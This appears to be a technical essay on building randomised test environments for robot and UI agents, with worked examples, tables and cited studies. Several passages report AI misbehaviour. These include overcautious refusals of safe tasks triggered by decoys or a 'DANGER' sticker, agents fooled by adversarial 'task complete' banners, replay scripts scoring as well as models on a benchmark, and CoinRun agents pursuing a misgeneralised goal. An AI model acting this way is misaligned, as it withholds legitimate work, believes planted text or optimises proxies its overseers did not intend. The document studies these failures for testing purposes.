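Suppose the simulator paints a cold cooker ring red, and the robot carries a cup around the ring when it would have rested the cup on a black one. The robot has no heat sensor, so avoiding the red ring is the right decision. But a tester who has listed the ring's colour as a nuisance factor will record a failure of invariance, and will pass a robot that puts the cup down on the red ring.

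In one example from *SAVeS* (2026), a study of what sways the safety judgements of vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly agreed to carry out an instruction in a safe scene, but refused after the researchers added decoy circles, visual noise or a sticker reading "DANGER". The study counts all three refusals as mistakes because the real hazard hadn't changed. That seems right for the circles and the noise, which don't indicate danger. The sticker is less clear, since a person who found one on an appliance would have good reason to check before using it. The example is a single illustrated scene, so it doesn't show how often models behave this way.

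Whether an agent should obey a written warning depends partly on who put it there. Qian and colleagues told a real robot arm to stack cups while a note reading "STOP" was in front of it. The arm kept stacking, which they count as correct because the instruction hadn't authorised it to follow the note. Their reasoning is partly persuasive, since anyone can leave a note and a robot that obeyed every note would be easy to hijack. But a stop sign beside a dangerous machine usually comes from whoever runs the building. The tester has to decide which notices the agent should obey, because ignoring one can be either sensible resistance to manipulation or excessive invariance, where behaviour stays the same when it should change.

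The direction of a change in behaviour matters too. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, studied CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. He scored 2,000 road photographs by comparing their best match among hazardous descriptions, such as "a cyclist in the lane", with their best match among safe ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". He then degraded the photographs in seven ways, at five strengths, and counted how often the verdict flipped:

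| Change to the photograph | All flips | Hazardous to safe | Safe to hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Occlusion | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

Motion blur mostly changed CLIP's verdicts from hazardous to not hazardous, whereas occlusion mostly did the reverse. The strongest occlusion covered 60% of the picture, and it is reasonable to treat a road as hazardous when most of it is hidden. A matching score doesn't show that CLIP's verdicts changed for that reason, but a test that reported only the total number of changes would count these new alarms in the same way as lost hazards. The figures measure changes from the model's first verdict, which may have been wrong, and Richards did not test an agent that drives.

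### Training an agent to ignore the cue

If developers train an agent on the same variants, the damage can last beyond the test. When the ring's colour is unrelated to its heat, the robot has no reason to learn to use the colour. What it learns instead depends on whether the reward includes a penalty for putting a cup on a hot ring. Suppose the ring is hot half the time, resting a cup on it saves time worth 1, and the penalty is 10. With every ring recoloured, resting a cup there earns an average of 1 − 10/2, or −4, so the robot learns never to use the ring. If the reward leaves out the penalty, the robot learns to use the ring whenever it is convenient. It ignores the colour in both cases, but only in the second will it put cups on hot rings in a real kitchen.

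Randomisation can remove useful features in image recognition. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) studied a common training method that randomly shifts an image's colours and teaches a network to describe the original and shifted versions in the same way. They argue that this helps the network recognise cars, which come in many colours, but makes it worse at recognising things like birds and food, whose colour helps identify them. A gentler colour change they designed gave better results on datasets where colour matters. Their networks only classified pictures, so this is evidence about what a network retains, not about safe behaviour.

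Qi and Yang's stove task comes closer to the harm in question. A robot policy trained with random colours across the whole picture succeeded in 25% of trials with the green light and 19% with the red one. Their own system, which recoloured only selected objects and left the stove light alone, succeeded in 88% and 71%. However, the two systems also used different visual encoders, the part of the network that processes the image. Across seven other tasks, tested with unfamiliar object colours, the first system averaged 19.1% and theirs averaged 72.5%. The first system was therefore weak even on tasks without a signal light, and may have failed at the stove for the same reasons.

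A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, changing only whether the randomisation affected the light. It would also count how often the robot competently carried out the action for the wrong colour, because that error, unlike dropping the pot, would be a sign that the robot was ignoring the light.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) give related evidence that doesn't involve visual randomisation. They trained robot policies only on safe tasks, such as putting a power bank on a tray, and then asked for hazardous versions that needed similar movements, such as putting it on a cooktop. On a real robot arm, one policy completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. After they added training examples in which the robot backed away from the hazardous tasks, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the hazardous ones. The robot hadn't learned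 to refuse when hazards made no difference to its training. A robot trained with random ring colours and no penalty for heat is in the same position.

A policy trained on varied colours can still use colour when the task calls for it, as a small experiment in *ReShoot* (2026) shows. The paper describes a way of re-rendering recorded robot demonstrations with a new appearance. In the experiment, which used a real robot, the instruction named a blue cube and there was another object nearby. The policy trained only on the original recordings never delivered the blue cube in 21 trials, while the one also trained on re-rendered versions delivered it in 9, a modest success rate.

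### An audit of the factors

To avoid these problems, a tester can audit the randomised factors before running any tests. The audit starts from the hazards, because a list of factors such as "texture" and "lighting" doesn't show what might go wrong.

Published benchmarks are a good source for the list of hazards. *GuardianBench* (2026) covers 93 sources of danger in 14 categories that experts have verified, with links to regulatory definitions. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 13 categories, including excessive force, getting too close to something hot, and entering forbidden areas. The tester should add any rules specific to the task, such as not opening a user's private messages. *GuardianBench* also pairs each scene with a safe and a hazardous instruction, since many dangers arise only from the combination of scene and instruction. A metal bowl beside a microwave is harmless if the robot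 is told to wash it but dangerous if the robot is told to heat soup in it. The tester therefore has to repeat the audit when the instructions change.

The next step is to trace each hazard to the cues the agent could see, such as the wet floor's shine or the hot ring's glow. *EMBGuard* (2026), a safety filter for robots' plans, separates hazards (a wet floor, an exposed wire) from the harm they might cause (a fall, a shock). For this audit, the tester also needs to separate hazards from their cues. Losing one cue may not matter if the hazard has several, but if it has only one, like the ring, the tester needs to protect that cue or supply another.

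The tester then checks every factor against every cue, including factors that seem to have nothing to do with it. For the hob, part of the check might look like this:

| Factor | How it could hide the heat | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the ring | Red no longer means hot | Tie the colour to the temperature |
| Colour of the lamps | Strong red light makes a cold ring look hot | Use only warm to cool white light |
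| Brightness of the room | Strong light washes out the glow | Set an upper limit |
| Position of the camera | The ring is outside the picture | Use only positions that show the ring |
| Extra objects | A bowl stands between the camera and the ring | Keep objects out of that line of sight |
| Blur | The edge of the ring becomes vague, but the glow stays red | Keep, up to a limit |
| Colour of the walls | None | Keep |

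The tester can catch mistakes in this table by rendering each variant twice, once with a hot ring and once with a cold one, and comparing the pictures. Everything else stays the same, so if the two pictures match, the cue has gone. This check will miss a simulator that swaps red and black in half the scenes. The pictures in each pair still differ, even though a red ring could be either hot or cold.

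To catch that case, the tester can train a small network to predict the temperature from pictures across the whole range of variants, and test it on new ones. If it is nearly always right, the pictures still contain the information. A score near 50% means either that the cue is gone or that the network is poor, so someone should look at the pictures.

When randomising a factor could remove a cue, the tester has three options. The first is to keep the cue fixed, as Qi and Yang did by recolouring chosen objects and leaving the stove light alone. The second is to vary the cue together with the hazard, so that it keeps its meaning. The third is to drop the factor from the test, which is simple in a system like *InstructMove*, where each task has its own list of active factors. Dropping a factor reduces coverage the most. For example, a test that never changes the lighting can't show how the robot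 behaves in the evening.

### Varying a cue without breaking its meaning

Freezing every cue makes the test too easy for the features where a mistake matters most, because real cues vary. Signs get dirty, indicator lights dim with age, and sunlight can wash out the glow of a hob. If every hot ring in the test is the same shade of red, a robot can pass by learning to recognise that shade, and may then fail in a kitchen where hot rings look orange.

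But a cue can vary a great deal without losing its meaning. The simulator needs one range of appearances for hot rings and another for cold ones. Hot rings might be anything from dull orange to bright red, in different sizes and patterns, while cold ones might be anything from pale grey to black. The recolouring calculation gives a way to check the two ranges. For each possible appearance, take the smaller of its chance when the ring is hot and its chance when the ring is cold, and add these up to get the overlap. The best possible guess is then right with probability

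1 − overlap/2

In the earlier example, the overlap was p, the fraction of recoloured scenes. If the two ranges don't overlap at all, a good enough observer can always tell hot from cold, however varied the rings look.

Lighting can vary in a similar way. Zini and colleagues' gentler colour change imitates real light sources, from warm lamps to bluish daylight, by multiplying the picture's red, green and blue values by those of the new light. All the surfaces shift together, so a red sign stays redder than the grey wall behind it, whereas ordinary colour jitter can turn the sign blue. For a glowing ring, it is better to change the lamps inside the simulator, because editing the picture would also tint the ring's own light, which a new ceiling lamp wouldn't do.

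Fading is harder to handle, because a cue that fades completely is the same as no cue. Suppose one hot ring in ten is so faint that it looks exactly like a cold one. The overlap is 0.1, so the best guess is still right 95% of the time. But one in eleven of the rings that look cold is hot, and the robot must never put a cup on a hot ring. To be sure of obeying that rule, it would have to stop putting cups on any ring, even a cold one. A few faint rings would therefore change the right behaviour in every scene with a dark ring.

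Real hobs have the same problem, since a ring stays hot for some time after it stops glowing. Many solve it with a small warning light that stays on until the surface has cooled. The tester can likewise let the glow fade only in scenes where a warning light remains visible, and can also vary the light's position and brightness.

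## Building the randomised environments

After using the audit to identify which factors are safe to vary, the tester must decide how much each can vary, how the simulator selects values, which factors vary together and what stays fixed. Published tests make these choices differently, even some that share a name.

### Ranges for a simulated scene

RoboVerse, a shared platform for robot simulation, offers four levels of randomisation. In its *Tutorial 12*, Level 0 changes nothing, Level 1 changes materials or swaps the table or the whole room, Level 2 also changes the lighting, and Level 3 also moves the camera. In *Action-to-Action Flow Matching*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested box-closing policies at the same four levels, but with wider ranges. Wang and colleagues have their own three presets, Low, Mid and High.

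| Factor | RoboVerse | Jia and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | Wood or metal table, or a choice of 5 tables or 12 rooms | New background textures | New textures for 50% of eligible groups of surfaces (Low) or 70% (Mid, High) |
| Brightness of main light | 16,000–30,000 | 12,000–45,000 | Changes of 0.15, with an added spotlight half the time |
| Colour of light | 2,700–6,000 K | 2,500–6,500 K | Changes of 0.15 |
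| Camera position | Up to 10 cm | Up to 20 cm horizontally and 10 cm upwards | Up to 1 cm (Mid, High) |
| Camera angle | Up to 5° | None given | Up to 0.05 radians, about 3° (Mid, High) |
| Lens | Field of view of 45–60° | None given | Field of view changed by up to 2° (Mid, High), plus distortion and zoom (High) |
| Extra objects | Three pieces of fruit, in one type of scene | None given | Up to three (High) |

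The first two columns give brightness in the simulator's own units. Colour is in kelvins, and lower values mean yellower light.

A level's name therefore isn't enough to specify a test. "Level 3" allows a camera shift of 10 cm in one column and 20 cm in the next, and the box moves in Jia and colleagues' Level 0 but not in the tutorial's. Brightness values also have to be reported with the renderer's name, because the range can change with the renderer. The tutorial raises the main light's range to 22,000–40,000 for path tracing, a slower and more realistic way of drawing the scene.

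The right range depends on where the agent will work. Shifting the camera by 1 cm represents a camera that has been knocked, while shifting it by 20 cm represents one mounted by a different installer. A tester who knows the building can measure the lamps and photograph the surfaces. Yang and colleagues suggest a library of synthetic and real backdrops. The range should stop before the target or a warning becomes hard to see.

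Wang and colleagues' High preset adds up to three distractor objects where there is room, which was the case in only 38 of 100 tasks, so an average over all 100 is a poor measure of their effect. In RoboVerse, objects that the randomiser adds have no physics, so the arm passes straight through them. The agent can't know this and may sensibly steer round them, while a careless one will never register a collision with them.

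To imitate an imperfect camera, the High preset bends the image, shifts its centre by up to 8 pixels (the image is 320 pixels wide) and enlarges it by up to 12%. None of the three sets of ranges includes pixel noise, the grain that a real sensor produces in poor light. A tester who adds it should draw the noise strength once per episode but generate new noise for every frame, because a frozen pattern would look more like dirt on the lens.

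Some settings that sound visual also change the physics. RoboVerse's material randomiser can draw a new friction coefficient, from 0.3 to 0.7, along with the new surface, so the tester has to switch that part off. Swapping the table doesn't change the movement the arm has to make, because RoboVerse raises or lowers both the robot and the objects to suit the new table.

### Appearance and content in software

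Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, built six small apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, to measure how reliably UI agents work when an app's design or data changes. Each app reads its appearance and its data from YAML files, which are plain text files that list settings and their values. For the calendar agent, an invented file might look like this:

```yaml
appearance:
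  theme: dark
  font: Georgia
  font_size: 16
  menu_position: right
content:
  language: English
  events:
    - title: Dentist
      day: Tuesday
      time: "10:00"
```

A script can write thousands of such files, one per variant. Keeping the two halves separate matters because only the first changes appearance alone. Ullrich and colleagues' appearance variants use light, dark and black-and-white themes and a font that imitates brush lettering. Their content variants use longer descriptions, misleading descriptions, adversarial text and a German translation.

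The adversarial text might include a banner saying that the task is complete. An agent that stops when it sees this banner has believed a false statement, which is a different fault from failing to navigate the interface in dark mode. A tester who averaged the two results would not know whether the agent needed to perceive the interface better or be more sceptical of what it reads. Misleading text therefore needs a separate test, in which the tester has decided what the agent should believe and from whom.

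Other content changes alter the task. If the new calendar has two appointments on Tuesday, "cancel Tuesday's appointment" becomes ambiguous, and a good agent would ask which one. The German version also tests whether the agent can read German.

Layout is an appearance factor that the tester shouldn't leave out, because an agent can pass a test of themes without looking at the screen. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a model's successful episodes and replayed them blindly. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with fixed starting states, the replay script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model itself 70.6%. If a model solves a task with probability p and the script's makers record k attempts, the script has a success to replay with probability

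1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so five attempts at a task that the model solves 30% of the time give the script an 83% chance. Such a script would also be perfectly invariant to the colour theme.

Their own benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 Android apps and varies the stored data, the theme and the agent's starting screen, with about ten options for each. The script's success rate fell to 6.9% there, while the model's was 45.7%. A test of invariance should keep the data and the starting screen the same within each pair of runs and vary them between pairs, because they aren't nuisance factors.

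### Rules for picking values

The simplest rule is to draw each value independently, with every part of the range equally likely. This gives an unbiased estimate of average behaviour over the range. It works well for camera shifts but badly for factors whose largest value is many times their smallest. If an object's mass can range from 0.1 to 10 kg, 91% of uniform draws will be above 1 kg. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for finding where robot arms fail, instead draws mass and friction evenly on a logarithmic scale, which would put half of the draws in this example below 1 kg. Logarithmic draws also suit brightness, because they make halving the light as likely as doubling it.

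Random draws also leave gaps and clusters. *ROBOGATE* uses Latin hypercube sampling to avoid these in its first 20,000 simulated trials. With 100 variants, for example, this method divides the brightness range into 100 equal slices and takes one value from each. It does the same for every other factor, then shuffles each factor's values before combining them into variants. The variants cover each factor evenly but include only a tiny share of the possible combinations.

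A grid uses a few fixed values of each factor and runs every combination. It is easy to repeat and to read, but it grows quickly. Eight factors with three values each make 6,561 variants. A grid also misses problems that occur only between the chosen values. If the tester tries lamps at 3,000 K and 6,000 K, a problem that occurs only around 4,500 K will go unnoticed.

A severity scale increases one factor in steps and holds everything else constant. Moving the camera by 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm, in a random direction each time, shows roughly where the agent's behaviour begins to change. Wang and colleagues' Low, Mid and High presets mainly increase the number of factors, and the lighting changes by the same amount in all three. They point out that these presets are not severity scales. RoboVerse's levels also accumulate factors, so Level 2 shows the effect of lighting only in rooms that already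 have new textures. The six-step version of Jia and colleagues' method succeeded in 100% of episodes at Level 0 and in 38%, 42% and 38% at Levels 1, 2 and 3. These figures can't show whether lighting alone would have lowered the success rate.

### One factor at a time, or several together

Changing one factor at a time is the direct way to find what causes a change in an agent's behaviour. If only the theme differs between runs and the agent reliably behaves differently, the theme is responsible. Ullrich and colleagues did this in their main experiments, applying each change to all six apps at once. This method also needs few variants. Eight factors with three values each need 17, including the reference setting.

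The weakness is that every variant stays close to the reference. Suppose, in invented figures, that a robot succeeds 90% of the time in the reference kitchen, 88% with a white worktop, 86% in dim light and 40% with both. Tests of single factors would predict about 84% for the combination. Writing S for the success rate, the interaction between the two factors is

S(white, dim) − S(white, normal) − S(oak, dim) + S(oak, normal)

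which comes to 40 − 88 − 86 + 90, or −44 percentage points. An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects simply add up.

Interactions also occur in real tests. Ullrich and colleagues found that a higher screen resolution usually helped UI-TARS, an agent that works from screenshots alone, but made it perform significantly worse with the dark theme. Testing resolution only with the light theme would have led to the wrong advice.

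Drawing every factor at random covers many combinations but makes causes harder to identify. D'Oro and colleagues address this with matched pairs. They compare two configurations that differ only in theme, repeat the comparison with other data and starting screens, and do the same for each other factor. This measures the effect of a theme across many settings, whereas a one-at-a-time test measures it in only one.

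To trace the cause of a single failure, the tester can reset one factor at a time to its reference value and run the episode again. Suppose the robot drops a cup in a variant with a white worktop, dim light and a shifted camera. If resetting the worktop alone prevents the drop, and so does resetting the light alone, the failure needed both the white worktop and the dim light. When the agent chooses its actions partly at random, the tester needs to repeat each rerun several times.

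### Matched seeds and what to hold fixed

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. With matched seeds, each variant starts from the same latent state as its unrandomised counterpart. In Wang and colleagues' paired episodes, for example, the shared seed determines how far the robot (up to 5 cm) and the objects (up to 2 cm) start from their usual places.

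Matching makes the comparison more precise as well as fairer. If B₀ and B₁ are the scores for the same starting state in the reference setting and in a variant, then

Var(B₁ − B₀) = Var(B₁) + Var(B₀) − 2Cov(B₁, B₀)

A cup that starts at the back of the worktop is hard to reach whatever the wallpaper, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together. This positive covariance makes the difference between them vary less than it would between unrelated runs. The tester can also see which starting states changed from success to failure.

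If all the randomisation draws on one generator, switching on random lighting uses up numbers that would otherwise have placed the cups, so the cups move even when the seed is the same. RoboVerse therefore gives each randomiser its own generator, seeded with a base number plus a fixed offset. With a base of 42, the scene uses 42, the box's material 43 and the table's material 44.

Under this scheme, consecutive base seeds such as 42, 43 and 44 reuse the same random sequences. Seed 43 starts the box's generator in the first run and the scene's generator in the second, so draws that should be independent come from the same sequence. The tutorial's offsets go up to 100, so spacing base seeds 1,000 apart avoids the overlap.

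The instruction, the physics, the time limit and the agent's own settings should also stay fixed, unless one of them is being tested. The variant should stay the same throughout an episode. RoboVerse's demonstration script draws new values every 60 simulation steps by default, which is reasonable for training, but a robot being tested would see the worktop change from wood to metal as it reached for a cup. Matched seeds don't remove the agent's own randomness, so the tester should also run each reference episode twice and check how often the agent's behaviour differs between the two runs.

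### Searching for rare failures

Uniform draws seldom find failures that need an unusual combination. Suppose a robot fails only when the light, the camera angle and the worktop colour all fall in one particular tenth of their ranges. The chance of drawing such a variant is one in a thousand. The chance of meeting at least one in n draws is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is under 10% for 100 draws and 63% for 1,000. It takes about 3,000 draws to reach 95%.

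An active search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. *ROBOGATE* runs 20,000 evenly spread trials, then 10,000 more in the region where the first set succeeded 30–70% of the time. Trials there reveal the most about where success turns into failure. Many of the failures in *ROBOGATE* aren't failures of invariance, because it varies mass and friction among other things. But a tester could use the same two stages for lighting and camera position.

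*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) compares a search method called PROBE with random search on the vision models of a robot that refurbishes laptops. The original model's average failure rate was 26.3% under PROBE and 9.9% under random search. For a second version of the model, the rates were 23.3% and 6.4%. PROBE also found failures that needed smaller changes to the image. These tests covered perception on separate images, and searching over whole episodes takes far more computation per trial.

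A failure rate from a search doesn't estimate how often an agent will fail in ordinary use, because the search went looking for trouble. If the tester knows the probability Q(e) with which the search chose each variant e, weights can correct for this. With P(e) as the original probability, n as the number of trials and F(e) as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

(1/n) × Σ F(e) P(e)/Q(e)

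If the search runs half its trials in the dimmest tenth of the range, each failure there gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the failure rate, and each failure elsewhere gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Many search methods never specify Q, the distribution they sample from. With those methods, it is simpler to estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample and use the search only to find examples of failures.

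A search also quickly finds variants that nobody could solve. Turning off the lights, for example, will make a robot miss a cup. The search therefore has to stay within variants that have passed the checks below.

### Checking the variants

A failure is evidence about the agent only if the variant was fair. *F4R* (2026), a system that retrains robots on reconstructions of their own failures, discards any random draw that changes the meaning of the task, starts with objects colliding, puts an object outside the workspace or makes the task infeasible. The same rules work for a test as long as the tester applies them before the agent runs, because discarding variants after seeing the agent fail would make any agent look robust.

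Rejecting draws also changes the mix of variants. Suppose the cups are white or blue, the worktop is white or brown, and the tester discards white cups on a white worktop. White cups then appear only on brown worktops, so comparing white cups with blue ones also partly compares worktops. The tester should publish how many draws each rule removed and compare cup colours only on brown worktops, where both colours appear.

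For DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues run three automatic checks on every configuration before giving it to any agent. The coherence check ensures that a task's details agree with the data already in the app. The feasibility check ensures that the task can be done, for example that an account has enough money for a transfer. The third check removes trivial cases, in which the task is already complete at the start. DigiWorld has more than 3.2 million configurations, too many to check by hand. D'Oro and colleagues reviewed ten other benchmarks and found none with an automated process that checked all three properties for every configuration.

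Robot scenes need a physical check too. *ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated scenes from single photographs and tests them by running the physics for 300 steps and looking for objects that fall or overlap. It also replays a real robot's movements in each scene it tests for task support. The layout supports the task if the simulated gripper can still grasp the object and carry it to the target without a collision. The paper compares its method with a rival on five scenes, chosen because both methods had produced stable versions of them. The replay worked in all five of *ROBOSNAP*'s reconstructions and in two of the rival's.

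Replay is even more useful for variants that should differ only in appearance. In a deterministic simulator, replaying the actions from a successful reference episode in the variant should move every object exactly as it did originally. If a cup slides further than before, the randomiser has changed the friction. For software, the script should select buttons by name, because replayed click positions will fail if a button moves.

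A blind replay doesn't test whether the agent receives enough information to do the task, because the script doesn't use that information. A person should therefore attempt a sample of variants using only what the agent receives, at the same resolution and from the same camera. Someone with a full view of the scene might find an easy solution that the agent couldn't see. If people who can do the reference task fail in one part of the range, the tester should narrow the range to exclude it.

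The success detector also needs checking, because one that compares screenshots may fail an agent just because the theme is dark. It is better to read the result from the latent state, as D'Oro and colleagues do by querying the app's database. Ullrich and colleagues count a task as complete only if the app's whole state matches a target state. This also catches an agent that adds the right appointment but deletes another, although the tester has to work out a new target whenever the starting data changes.

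In a robot simulator, the detector usually checks positions. *ROBOGATE* requires the object to rest stably within 3 cm of its target. New textures can't affect this check, but a different table height might. A simple way to test any detector is to run it on a known success, a known failure and an agent that does nothing, using environment variants from every part of the randomisation range.

### A specification for the hob

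The tester might write the following specification for the robot that moves cups past a hot ring. The figures are invented, and a real tester would take them from the kitchens where the robot will work.

| Factor | Reference | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Worktop | Oak | 40 textures that the robot did not see in training |
| Walls | White | 40 colours and patterns |
| Cups | Blue | 10 colours, all distinguishable from the worktop |
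| Brightness | Normal | Half to double, on a logarithmic scale |
| Colour of lamps | 4,000 K | 2,700–6,000 K |
| Camera | Standard mount | Up to 2 cm and 3° away, with the ring in view |
| Pixel noise | None | Standard deviation of 0–5 on a scale of 0–255 |
| Hot ring | Bright red | Dull orange to bright red |
| Cold ring | Dark grey | Pale grey to black |

The cups' positions and weights and the ring's temperature vary between pairs of episodes but not within a pair. The ring is hot in half of the pairs. The simulator draws a complete variant at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Friction, worktop height, the instruction and the time limit never change. There are no distractor objects, so the claim about a similar path can remain.

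The tester runs every starting state twice in the reference kitchen, once more with all the factors drawn at random, and once more for each factor, with only that factor changed. The tester then searches separately for combinations in which the robot puts a cup on a hot ring, and leaves those results out of the averages.

First, a script replays successful reference episodes in each variant to confirm that the physics is unchanged. People looking through the robot's camera then try to move the cups and say whether the ring is hot. The success detector reads the cups' positions. A second detector records any contact between a cup and the ring, along with the ring's temperature, regardless of the ring's colour.

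## Adding trials in which behaviour ought to change

A robot that ignored its camera would pass any test of invariance to appearance, like the script that blindly replayed a UI agent's clicks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. It is perfectly robust because no alteration to an image can change its answer, but it is wrong whenever the image shows something else.

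Checking accuracy as well would expose this classifier, but not every system that ignores something important. In another example from the same paper, the task is to say which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the dimensions, and it still gets almost 100% of ordinary test points right. Tests in which the answer should change find failures only on the inner sphere, where a point can move to the outer sphere through the ignored dimensions without changing the classifier's answer. Tests in which the answer should stay the same find failures only on the outer sphere, where a point can slide along the sphere into the ignored dimensions until it seems closer to the centre and the answer changes.

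An invariance test therefore also needs sensitivity trials, in which the tester changes something relevant and checks that the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### The two-by-two design

For the robot beside the hob, the tester can run each starting state four times, once for each combination of worktop (the usual oak or a new white one) and ring temperature (cold or hot). The ring's glow changes with its temperature, and everything else stays the same, including the positions of the cups. The tester records whether the robot rests a cup on the ring.

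The trial is informative only if the robot would use the ring when it is cold. A robot that always carries the cup straight to the tray will never touch a hot ring, whether or not it notices heat. The tester should therefore use separate practice runs to find starting states from which the robot often rests a cup on a cold ring. Picking these states from the test runs would inflate the figures for the cold ring.

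The results might follow any of four patterns. These invented figures give the percentage of episodes in which the robot rests a cup on the ring:

| Pattern | Oak, cold | Oak, hot | White, cold | White, hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and attentive | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Fragile | 80 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Indifferent | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Responding to the wrong cue | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The robust and attentive robot uses the ring when it is cold and avoids it when it is hot, whatever the worktop looks like. The fragile robot does this only in the familiar kitchen. The indifferent robot ignores the heat everywhere. The last robot avoids the ring whenever the worktop is white, perhaps because most of the hot rings in its training were in a white kitchen.

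An ordinary invariance test with a cold ring would compare only the first and third columns, and the indifferent robot would pass. A sensitivity trial in the oak kitchen would compare only the first two columns, and would give the same result for the indifferent robot and the one that responds to the worktop. The fragile robot would pass both tests, because its fault appears only when the white worktop and the hot ring occur together. Other fragile robots would be easier to catch, such as one that drops cups whenever the worktop is white.

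Let r(a, h) be the percentage for appearance a and heat h. The effect of heat under each appearance is

r(a, cold) − r(a, hot)

For the attentive robot, this is 80 points with both worktops. For the fragile one, it is 80 points with oak and 20 with white. For the other two, it is zero with both, although the last robot's figures change by 80 points when the worktop changes.

Even with all four cells, a tester can miss a wrong cue by not varying it separately. Suppose a kettle stood beside the ring whenever the ring was hot in training, and the robot learned to avoid rings with a kettle beside them. If the test scenes also put a kettle beside every hot ring, this robot will score 80, 0, 80 and 0, like the attentive one. To tell them apart, the tester has to put the kettle beside a cold ring and take it away from a hot one.

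### The coin in CoinRun

The kettle is an invented example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the episode and gives the only reward, 10 points.

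They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the far right beside a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right.

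This could also mean that the agent had learned to go to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept moving right. The training method also produces a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

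Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent also ran past coins in the middle of the level. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward stayed almost the same, which suggests that it had only been bumping into coins on its way to the end. Langosco and colleagues found a slightly different result. Their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence, but the agent was clearly not heading for it.

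A later experiment in *CoinRun* shows that a success rate can mislead without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the original way on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 new ones with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate alone could be mistaken for moderate skill at pursuing the coin. The 3.63-point difference is too large to be luck over so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think it probably comes from dodging monsters and lava. In one level, their agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

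The researchers' own agent got 71.70%. After a person picked which of two candidate goals was correct, the agent trained further on the new levels without receiving any reward from them. The method is proprietary and comes from the researchers' own company, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If the figure is accurate, an agent that ignores the coin and one that seeks it score only about 16 points apart in this test. A tester could widen the difference by putting the coin where an agent running right would rarely touch it, such as on a side platform.

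### Choosing the factor to vary

Changing CoinRun's backgrounds would not have exposed the wrong goal. The coin would still have been at the right-hand end of every level, so an agent heading for the coin would have behaved the same as one heading for the end. More variety of this sort doesn't help: Shah and colleagues had almost 100 million levels available for training, and the agent still learned to run to the end. Moving the coin exposed the wrong goal because it separated the coin from the end of the level, and the two had always gone together in training.

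A small amount of the right variety can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it then found coins anywhere in the level. Other tasks need more variety. In a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

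*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training sets in which only a few levels, called distinguishing levels, separate the intended goal from its substitute. When these levels were rare enough, agents trained by domain randomisation still learned the wrong goal. The paper proposes training more often on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This method usually found the rare levels and prevented the problem, although one version did worse than ordinary domain randomisation in one task.

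Rare distinguishing levels can also disappear into a test's average. If a fraction q of the test levels are distinguishing, and an agent with the wrong goal succeeds at rate s₁ in the others and s₂ in these, its overall success rate is

(1 − q)s₁ + qs₂

With s₁ at 95%, s₂ at 55% and q at 1%, the result is 94.6%, too small a drop from s₁ to notice. The tester therefore has to build the distinguishing cases on purpose and report them separately.

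To find candidates, the tester can list everything that stayed the same throughout training, or always occurred together with the goal. In this table, the first three cases come from Langosco and colleagues and the others from Shah and colleagues:

| Task | Constant in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese elsewhere | Went to the top right corner |
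| Find a yellow line in a maze | Target both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem (89%) |
| Use keys to open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it had no use for |
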